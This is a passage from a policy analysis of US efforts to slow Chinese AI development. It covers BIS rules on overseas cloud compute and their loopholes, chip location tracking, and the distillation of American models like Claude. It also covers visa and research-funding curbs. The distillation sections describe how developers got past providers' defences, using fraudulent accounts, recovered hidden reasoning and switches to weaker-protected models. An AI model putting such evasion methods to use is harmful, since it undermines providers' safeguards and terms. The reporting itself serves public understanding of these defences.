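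That limit is low, since even at full speed 760 H100s would need more than four years for a training run of 10^26 operations. According to WilmerHale, the AI diffusion rule let companies export more than twice as much in a small order without a licence. A Chinese company can't get round the limit by splitting a training run across several sites, because BIS counts "linked data centers" that share work as one. China would need more than 1,500 unlinked sites below the limit to replace 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents.

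It is less clear whose computing power counts towards the 12 million. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide for Chinese companies, points out that the text could mean the amount each customer gets or the total for all covered customers. If four Chinese start-ups each rented 200 H100s in the same building, the operator would need a licence only on the second reading. The guide also lists the chips the rule covers, which range from Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, to its newest Blackwell models and include several from its rival AMD.

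### Who counts as Chinese

Like the older chip rules, this rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. It covers mainland China, Hong Kong (which US export law treats as part of China), Macau, and the other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance therefore counts as Chinese, but a Singaporean company with Chinese founders or engineers does not if it has no parent in China.

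The controls can also cover indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a data center may need a licence to serve a customer from another country if that customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Otherwise a Chinese developer could pay a foreign firm to do its training runs.

Oddly, the rule currently covers data centers abroad but not those in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in a data center in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

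### What suppliers and data centers must do

BIS has few people in Malaysia's data centers, so the rule requires hardware suppliers to find out who uses what they sell. A supplier must keep records of how a data center vets its customers, and these must show whether any of the customers have Chinese owners. If the data center refuses to answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a violation. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in export law already includes being aware that something is highly probable. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking. The supplier must also warn the buyer that renting the chips to Chinese companies later would need a licence.

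The obligation still applies after the chips are sold. If a data center in Brazil buys chips to serve local banks and two years later rents them to a Chinese laboratory, the operator needs a licence, even if it had nothing to do with importing the hardware. American companies that run data centers abroad are not exempt.

Data centers that were already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that guidance BIS published on 1 December sets the deadline at 17 February 2027. AnJie Broad warns operators that they must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Suppliers had a shorter grace period. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), shipments already on their way on 19 November could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived by 21 December.

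An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't say which existing prohibition the operator would be breaking. Operators still have reason to take the threat seriously, whatever its legal basis, because a data center that can't buy the next generation of American chips will soon have little to offer customers.

BIS also claims that much of the existing business was already illegal. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for" a Chinese company. BIS now says that this always included chips in a foreign data center where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Many of them had thought renting was legal, and National Law Review mocks BIS for discovering a ban that nobody had noticed for three years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS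 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims "contestable". They still give BIS bargaining power, because an operator in Johor with one large Chinese tenant may prefer to end the contract rather than argue in an American court about what the 2023 rule covered.

### Recommender systems, new countries and foundries

The new remote-access control exempts computing power that Chinese companies use only for commercial recommender systems, the software that selects which video or product a user sees next. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same security threat. Data centers can supply this computing power without a licence, but they have to report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, and excludes anything that generates new content.

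The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chip sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever its intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China unusually high in these countries. Buyers with headquarters or a parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, so an American cloud company can still build in Johor. Holland & Knight add the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for pre-approved companies, though the rule's own summary names only the five. BIS also says it may punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States.

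Some Chinese companies design their own chips and have them made in Taiwan or South Korea. The foundry can't easily tell whether a design will end up in a phone or in an AI data center. Since January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required foundries to presume that any advanced processor is an AI chip unless they can show otherwise. One way to show otherwise was for the foundry or the company that packaged the chip to certify its characteristics. ChinaTalk describes this certification as a loophole that let the industry clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence.

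According to National Law Review, the November rule removes two of the ways designers from China and certain other countries could overcome the presumption, and narrows the certification that remains. In most cases, BIS must now have approved the designer itself. The rule also affects designers from some friendly countries. Israeli designers, for example, can't qualify automatically and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

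### First effects in China

Most of the effects so far come from companies acting before they have to, because existing contracts can run until February. According to ChinaTalk, American officials objected to Oracle's deal to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent, reportedly for five years, and Oracle dropped it in early November, before the rule came out. TSMC and Samsung have paused chip shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most of the phone chips eventually.

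The firmest evidence comes from executives' public statements. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Mint also reports that Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. Executives have little to gain from telling investors that their products will be late, though they may like having an outside reason for slow progress.

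Reports about the start-ups rely on unnamed sources. Lin cites a Reuters report of 26 November that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. One source said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

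The rule probably didn't cause Z.ai's delay so far. GLM-5.5 was due in November, the rule took effect on 19 November, and data centers already serving Z.ai could continue to do so. Most of the delay up to then must have another cause, perhaps American companies' measures against distillation or the ordinary difficulty of finishing a model. The warning about Moonshot is more plausible as a forecast. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on Nvidia chips abroad.

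Any large effect should therefore show up in 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on remote access to do the most harm to the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. A laboratory that has finished pretraining can keep improving its model for some time with less computing power, so Chinese models could keep their rankings for months after the shortage begins.

The conglomerates' stockpiles of Nvidia chips should reduce the impact on them. Mint adds that many H200s are said to be in Hong Kong, where Beijing could gradually let them across the border, but it names no source for either the stockpiles or the chips in Hong Kong. Companies that only use AI have seen little effect. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the founder of one education company says that few firms that build AI applications train their own models,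 and that those that do can manage without the best chips.

### Enforcement

ChinaTalk calculates the rule's effective reach by multiplying the share of rented compute that the rule covers, the share of that compute that BIS doesn't license anyway, and the share of the remainder that doesn't leak. If the rule covered 95% of rented compute, BIS licensed a tenth of that, and a fifth of the rest leaked through intermediaries, the rule would stop about 68% of rented compute. In ChinaTalk's model, uncertainty about this percentage accounts for about half the spread in the number of months that the rule gains.

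About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, so on paper, officials could inspect most of it in a few days. However, Epoch AI follows large, visible data centers, so this figure may not include Chinese companies' smaller rentals elsewhere.

The exemption for recommender systems could undo much of that. DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a single company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Recommending videos is the core of ByteDance's business, so it could plausibly claim the exemption for many chips. The word "exclusively" rules out a cluster that both ranks videos and trains a chatbot. But the two kinds of work look much the same from outside the building, and BIS would need the operator's records to tell them apart. The analyst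 Chris McGuire has warned that a broad reading would make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

BIS has wide discretion over licences. For chips going to the five newly covered countries, it will consider the effect on national security and how well each government enforces export controls, but it names no factors for data centers with Chinese customers. Approving one set of applications would have roughly doubled the overseas compute available to Chinese companies. ByteDance and Alibaba asked to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to documents that the House of Representatives released on 19 November. BIS returned the applications without approving or refusing them, and a later official could still approve them under the current rule.

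BIS may not be keen on the rule. Its announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. ChinaTalk reports that BIS takes far longer to process licences than it did a few years ago, and the new rule will bring in more applications. For Chinese tenants, a slow answer has the same effect as a refusal, at least once the February deadline has passed. But the delays also affect buyers such as a Brazilian university or a maker of phone chips, and their complaints could lead the government to loosen the rule, just as complaints from industry and allies helped to end the AI diffusion rule.

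A court could also narrow the rule. BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud services, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. The requirement for new shipments looks fairly safe, since BIS has long controlled exports according to how the buyer will use them. Requiring a Malaysian company to get American permission to keep renting out chips it already owns is a bigger step, but it is the part of the rule that would take away compute China is using now.

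Leakage is the hardest of the three to estimate. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Nobody has proved wrongdoing in court, but the purchases show how much computing power can pass through one little-known intermediary. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, told Mint that middlemen might now lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule applies there too, but only if someone in the supply chain finds out who the real customer is.

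Location tracking is the main hope for dealing with smuggled chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had deployed its own tracking technology. A law would still help because it would bind Nvidia's competitors and would not depend on Nvidia's continued goodwill.

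One way to verify a chip's location is to time its answers to a trusted server. The server sends a message that only that chip can answer correctly and measures how long the answer takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Johor is nearly 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of China, so a server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was still in the region. A slow answer would not show that the chip had moved, because networks are often slow for other reasons. A smuggler might also keep the chip offline, where it would be hard to rent out but could still be used for training.

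Tracking chips' locations would not stop remote access. A laboratory in Beijing can use a chip in Johor around the clock without the chip leaving the location listed in its export papers.

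## Cutting off models

Chinese developers with no American chips can still train models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. Distillation may give them about six months of progress, so a cutoff that covered only chips would leave them one of their main ways of keeping up.

A chip shortage makes distillation more attractive. A developer that gives a hard problem to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, gets a good attempt right away, without using the computing power that reinforcement learning would need to find one.

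### How distillation works

The developer picks a skill, such as fixing software bugs, and collects thousands of tasks that require it. It sends the tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It throws out the bad answers, which is easy with code because the developer can run it to see whether it works. Then it trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers, much as in pretraining.

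Suppose the student can solve a certain problem once in 200 tries. On its own, it needs about 200 attempts to produce one success to learn from, but the developer can get a correct answer for it to imitate with one request to the teacher. Once the student solves such problems fairly often, the developer can improve it further with reinforcement learning.

The teacher can also grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude do this against set criteria, and such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. In some subjects, though, the reasoning that the teacher writes out before its final answer is the most valuable output. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, from which a student learns almost nothing about how to solve the next one.

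Developers that use distillation still need chips. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, and the developer still has to pretrain the student model and run it for customers. Reuters suggests that distillation could undercut American chip controls, while Anthropic argues that it strengthens the case for them because large-scale distillation takes advanced chips. Both can be right, since a developer that distills a skill avoids using the chips it would have needed to discover that skill, but still needs chips to train and run the model.

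### Licensed and unauthorized distillation

AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some licences let outsiders do the same. Anthropic objects to companies that copy Claude without permission, through fraudulent accounts, from a country where it doesn't sell Claude. Those accounts break its terms of service. It is less clear whether training on Claude's answers is also theft of intellectual property, and Reuters notes that distillation isn't illegal in itself.

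SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy because it had trained its own models on text scraped from the internet and faced many lawsuits over copyrighted material. Anthropic replied that distillation was legitimate when it followed the rules for licensed, open-source technology.

This dispute matters less for a plan to buy time, because a student model learns just as much from answers its developer obtained honestly. A government that wanted a longer lead would have to stop Chinese developers from learning from American models even when they had stolen nothing.

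### What the companies disclosed

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on OpenAI's models and disguising its methods to get past the company's defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

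Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), had much larger numbers. It covered activity the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and named seven Chinese developers. The table combines the February figures with the September figures reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
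|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | named again |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh developer was SenseTime, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they don't show which developers were distilling most intensively. DeepSeek's daily rate in July was more than three times Moonshot's average.

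The September total for Alibaba is hard to reconcile with an earlier figure. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. To reach the September total, Alibaba would have needed at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 5 June to the end of July, close to the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic observed. That is possible, but Anthropic may also have traced older traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter.

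Most of the campaigns concentrated on Claude's strengths. MiniMax targeted agentic coding, in which a model does a programming job on its own, editing files and running tests. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but it also asked Claude for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

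The counts cover all traffic, only part of which was teaching material in the ordinary sense. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' live conversations, some containing sensitive information, to Claude. Those exchanges both served the customers and provided training data. According to Infobae, Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work, including building its training infrastructure and researching model design.

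Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains from the copying "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't quantify them precisely.

### What outsiders can verify

Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses and data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies saw the same activity on their platforms. Outsiders cannot verify most of this because the records belong to Anthropic and its partners. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation.

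On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. In their advisory, the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They believe the companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The advisory also covers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the case no longer depends on Anthropic alone, though the agencies serve one side of the dispute.

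Reuters provides the most independent evidence. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found researchers using American models to write code and solve hard problems, companies selling software to automate the process, and officials encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. These documents confirm that the practice is widespread and fairly open in China, but not that the secret campaigns took place or that Anthropic's counts are right.

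China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", and the Chinese embassy in Washington said, according to TechRadar, that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. The accused developers themselves have said little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters in September.

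A more telling sign came in late November, when unnamed sources said that the crackdown on distillation and the chip rules threatened Chinese model development, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Chinese developers had learned little from American models, losing access to them would hardly matter. The evidence that they distill on a large scale is therefore good, but the evidence on how much they gain is still thin. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to American performance with far less compute.

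### How companies keep distillers out

The simplest measure is to refuse Chinese customers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Google and OpenAI are less strict. Google serves customers in Hong Kong and Singapore under rules that ban distillation, and OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its protections, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. The Financial Times, which the Atlantic Council cites, found that the two companies had supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

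That was legal, because the ownership test in the chip rules doesn't apply to the use of AI models. Each American company sets its own policy, so a Chinese developer can go to the most lenient one. In June, OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation.

A regional ban only works if the company knows who its customers are. Anthropic has tightened identity checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers abused most often. It also runs software that looks for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of near-identical requests to analyse data. Each request would look harmless on its own. Anthropic shares what it finds with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

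Anthropic and OpenAI also hide their models' full reasoning from users, which makes the answers less useful for training. In October, Anthropic said that its latest safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI said that in its own tests, attempts to recover its models' hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time before its changes and less than 1% afterwards, according to ChinaTalk. Both companies were reporting on their own defences. Anthropic also described its results as early, so distillers had had little time to adapt.

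If a 99% cut applied evenly to a campaign of Alibaba's size, about 1.5 million exchanges would still remain, ten times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Workarounds exist, and Anthropic expects attackers to find more.

Z.ai's behaviour suggests that defences matter, at least for the models that have them. According to Infobae, Z.ai first tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but gave up when Fable's defences proved harder to break and moved to the older Opus 4.6. That still gave Z.ai a model to learn from, though a weaker one. A company that wants to keep followers further behind has to protect its old models as well as its newest.

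### Penalties and government control

In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American AI (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan at the time would scare Chinese laboratories. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, writing that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology.

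According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), the US government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation by mid-October. Listing a start-up would probably do little to further restrict its chip supply, since it already can't legally buy the best chips. Financial sanctions could do real damage to Alibaba because it does business around the world, but that also makes them a bigger step for Washington.

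The government has also tried to control who may use the most capable models. In June, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable and Mythos, its models with the strongest cyber skills. The restrictions began around 12 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July after the department lifted them. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) says officials acted at least partly because they suspected that entities in China could use such models to attack American infrastructure.

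MacCarthy calls this a de facto licensing system, in which officials use export controls to decide whether each model is available to the public, only to approved users, or to no one. The Atlantic Council describes the directive as a brief experiment, after which the government went back to letting companies choose their customers. Three weeks of restrictions don't amount to a licensing system, but they showed that the government could impose one quickly.

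The power to hold back a model is an unusual way to buy time because it restrains American companies as well as Chinese ones. An official who can hold back a model to keep it from China could also hold it back until the developer has fixed a safety problem. Chip controls give the government no such power over American developers.

### What a company cannot hide

None of these measures stops Chinese developers from learning from American open-weight models. If an American company releases a model's weights, a developer in Shanghai can download them, run the model on its own chips and read all of the model's reasoning. It doesn't need an account that someone could close. American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so Chinese developers can't get the latest capabilities this way. But Zhou describes efforts to strengthen America's open-weight models as part of Washington's response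 to distillation, alongside technical defences and restrictions on Chinese models. Chinese developers can learn more from American open models as those models improve.

Published research raises a similar problem. A paper that explains a successful training method lets every reader skip the failed experiments that led to it. American companies could publish less, but researchers at other American companies and universities would then learn less too. Chinese laboratories also publish methods that American ones use, and they might stop publishing theirs.

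Agentic coding is probably the hardest case. A company can sell a maths answer while hiding the reasoning behind it, but a customer who pays for software has to receive the code itself. ChinaTalk points out that the customer also sees most of the steps, because the tools for editing files and running tests usually run on the customer's own machine. A developer can then train a model on the code that passes its tests, without seeing the hidden reasoning.

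Chinese developers also seem to have copied American models most in coding, where their own models come closest to matching them. MiniMax's coding campaign accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February. Alibaba's much larger campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks, and Xiaomi collected customers' coding sessions.

Supporters of a cutoff have particular reason to worry about coding skills. AI research is largely writing software, so a model that codes well on its own can help build its successor. It can also help write attacks on other people's systems. The claimed cuts of 90% or more are therefore least reassuring for coding, where a longer lead might matter most.

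A company can protect this kind of output only by refusing to sell it to people it hasn't vetted. Anthropic did that with Mythos Preview. A company with a mass-market coding product would turn away most of its customers if it did the same.

### Costs to users and to American companies

The defences already affect legitimate customers. Anthropic warns developers that its latest change may affect software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation or switches tools partway through, which ordinary programs also do. Its filters may block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to EconoTimes. A business that sends a million requests a day could still lose up to a thousand of them. In September, Anthropic resumed charging for some of the requests it blocks.

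Stricter checks would place a greater burden on legitimate users. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies have to trade off preventing misuse against giving customers easy access. Universities and security researchers are likely to be affected early, because distillers have abused the programmes that serve them. Hiding a model's reasoning also prevents outside scientists from studying it for signs that the model is behaving badly.

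MacCarthy argues that, after the June directive, Washington will find it hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models, because access to American ones might end overnight. Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's products, citing fears of American surveillance. If Beijing extended that to a full ban and enforced it against researchers, it would partly advance Washington's goal by cutting Chinese developers off from models they use to train their own.

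Accusations of theft also add to the pressure for an American ban on Chinese models. The Defense Department and some other agencies already forbid them on government systems, and some state attorneys general want Congress to extend the ban to all government devices. MacCarthy, citing the analyst Paul Triolo, lists several legal ways to impose a broader ban, including emergency economic powers and a prohibition limited to critical infrastructure.

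A broad ban would hurt American companies that have built products on Chinese models because the models are cheap and easy to adapt. Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and MacCarthy also names Perplexity, DoorDash, the coding tool Cursor and the legal software company Harvey. He cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of businesses' use of AI through the marketplace OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most businesses do, so the share across the whole economy is likely lower.

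A ban would do little to slow Chinese developers. They earn little from models that anyone can download free, and they would keep whatever they had already learned from American ones. Instead of a ban, MacCarthy proposes that independent auditors test all AI models, including Chinese ones, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sites that distribute open models would have to check that foreign ones had passed before hosting them.

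## Cutting off people and research ties

A cutoff can also apply to people. AI researchers know things that never appear in a paper or a model's answers, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a large training run that is going wrong. To keep that knowledge from China, the United States could admit fewer Chinese students and engineers, restrict what foreign staff may see, ban joint research and investment, or stop Americans from working for Chinese firms.

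The United States already restricts some work, research and investment ties with China. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The rule exempts published research and ordinary university teaching, so it probably affects chip designers more than AI researchers. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Treasury rules have restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies since January 2025, and in October 2026 the Treasury proposed a ban on certain investments in Chinese biotechnology, according to The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026).

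### Senator Hawley's bill

The broadest proposal is the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced on 29 January 2025. Starting 180 days after enactment, it would ban all trade in AI technology between the US and China. Its definition of AI includes any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", so it arguably covers spreadsheets. Downloading DeepSeek's weights would probably count as importing Chinese AI, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to 20 years in prison, the maximum prison term for breaking export controls.

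The bill would also forbid Americans to do AI research in China, or with any Chinese university, laboratory or company. They could not exchange information about AI research with these institutions either. The bill counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China, so a professor in Michigan could not write a paper on machine learning with a colleague at the University of Hong Kong. A university that broke the rule could pay up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Both would lose their federal grants. The ban would also cover permanent residents, who could face deportation for violating it.

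The investment ban in Senator Hawley's bill covers only AI companies that also help the Chinese military use civilian technology, help develop surveillance, or are involved in human rights abuses. His office's summary, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, describes it more broadly, as a ban on investing in Chinese AI development.

The bill is the widest proposal, but it contains no visa ban. A Chinese citizen could still study AI at Stanford and then work for Google, as long as she wasn't also working for a Chinese institution. Studying and then working in the US is the main way Chinese researchers join American AI.

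Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could harm American technical dominance. One obvious way is by cutting American developers off from Chinese methods and open models. The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 321 (119th) Bill Overview*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

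In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers of the most advanced systems take part in government testing before release. If Congress passed both this bill and Hawley's bill to cut off China, the US would have a cutoff and domestic oversight at the same time. But Hawley's stated reason for "cutting China off from American ingenuity" was economic superiority, not buying time for oversight.

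### Visas and research money

The Trump administration has changed direction on Chinese students, much as it has on chips. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" some students' visas, including those of students in critical fields. In August Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The next month he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers.

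In July 2026 the administration ended a 1978 policy that let foreign students stay for as long as their studies lasted, according to China Daily's *White House tightens rules for visa holders* (2026). *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) reports that the new limit is four years. American doctorates commonly take five years or more, so many doctoral students will need an extension to finish. The administration said the change would combat visa fraud and strengthen national security, but legal experts condemned it, according to *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (Quaggin, 2026).

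Research funders have moved more steadily toward cutting ties. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, used to approve work with restricted Chinese institutions case by case. In July 2026 it decided to ban all such work, including projects with those institutions' employees (Quaggin 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*).

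The Defense Department keeps a blacklist, the 1286 list, and may not fund any institution that works with a listed university. In October the department finished auditing 30 American universities. The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to the department's statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. Some of these actions were precautionary and ended relationships with institutions that weren't on the list.

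The list may soon grow. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked the department in October to add 58 universities and 62 laboratories, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools*. The universities include Tsinghua in Beijing, which educated some of China's best-known AI researchers. His committee also wants Congress to pass the SIRA Act, which would apply the same restrictions to research funded by any federal agency, as Financial Express' *What is the SIRA Act* explains.

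### Where the researchers are

American AI depends heavily on people who grew up in China. The best evidence starts with a 2020 study by the Paulson Institute, which promotes US-China ties. The study took a random sample of 175 papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and traced all 675 authors. It used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. By that measure, 29% were from China and 20% from the United States, but 59% worked or studied at American institutions and only 11% at Chinese ones.

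*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, followed up the 100 authors in this sample who had taken their first degree in China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

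That is a high rate for years that included a pandemic, visa delays and several failed prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists. It is close to an older finding by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that 91% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later. The Carnegie study may overstate the rate because it classified institutions by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing could count as having stayed at an American institution.

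The study is less informative about people choosing where to go now, because everyone in it had reached America by 2019, when Chinese companies offered few chances to work on the best models. When the Paulson Institute repeated its survey with papers from 2022, nearly half the authors were from China. Chinese institutions' share had risen to 28%, compared with 42% for American ones. More Chinese researchers seemed to be staying at home. Even so, 38% of the top researchers at American organisations that year had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

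### Who built DeepSeek's models

China's dependence on American training looks much weaker. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, searched OpenAlex, a public database of research, for the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five major papers and found career histories for 201. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States.

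In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, published an update by the same researchers that covered seven papers and 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers was almost unchanged, at 145 of 271, or 53.5%. The 80 authors with American ties had the strongest records, averaging 4,108 citations, and most were now in China.

Some of these career histories are probably wrong. Many Chinese researchers have the same name in Latin letters, so a database can easily merge two people into one. The first study lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Pfizer among the DeepSeek authors' affiliations. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving between China and the United States, although published accounts place his education and career in China. Mistakes like these mostly add false foreign affiliations, so the true share of researchers trained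 entirely in China may be higher than 53.5%.

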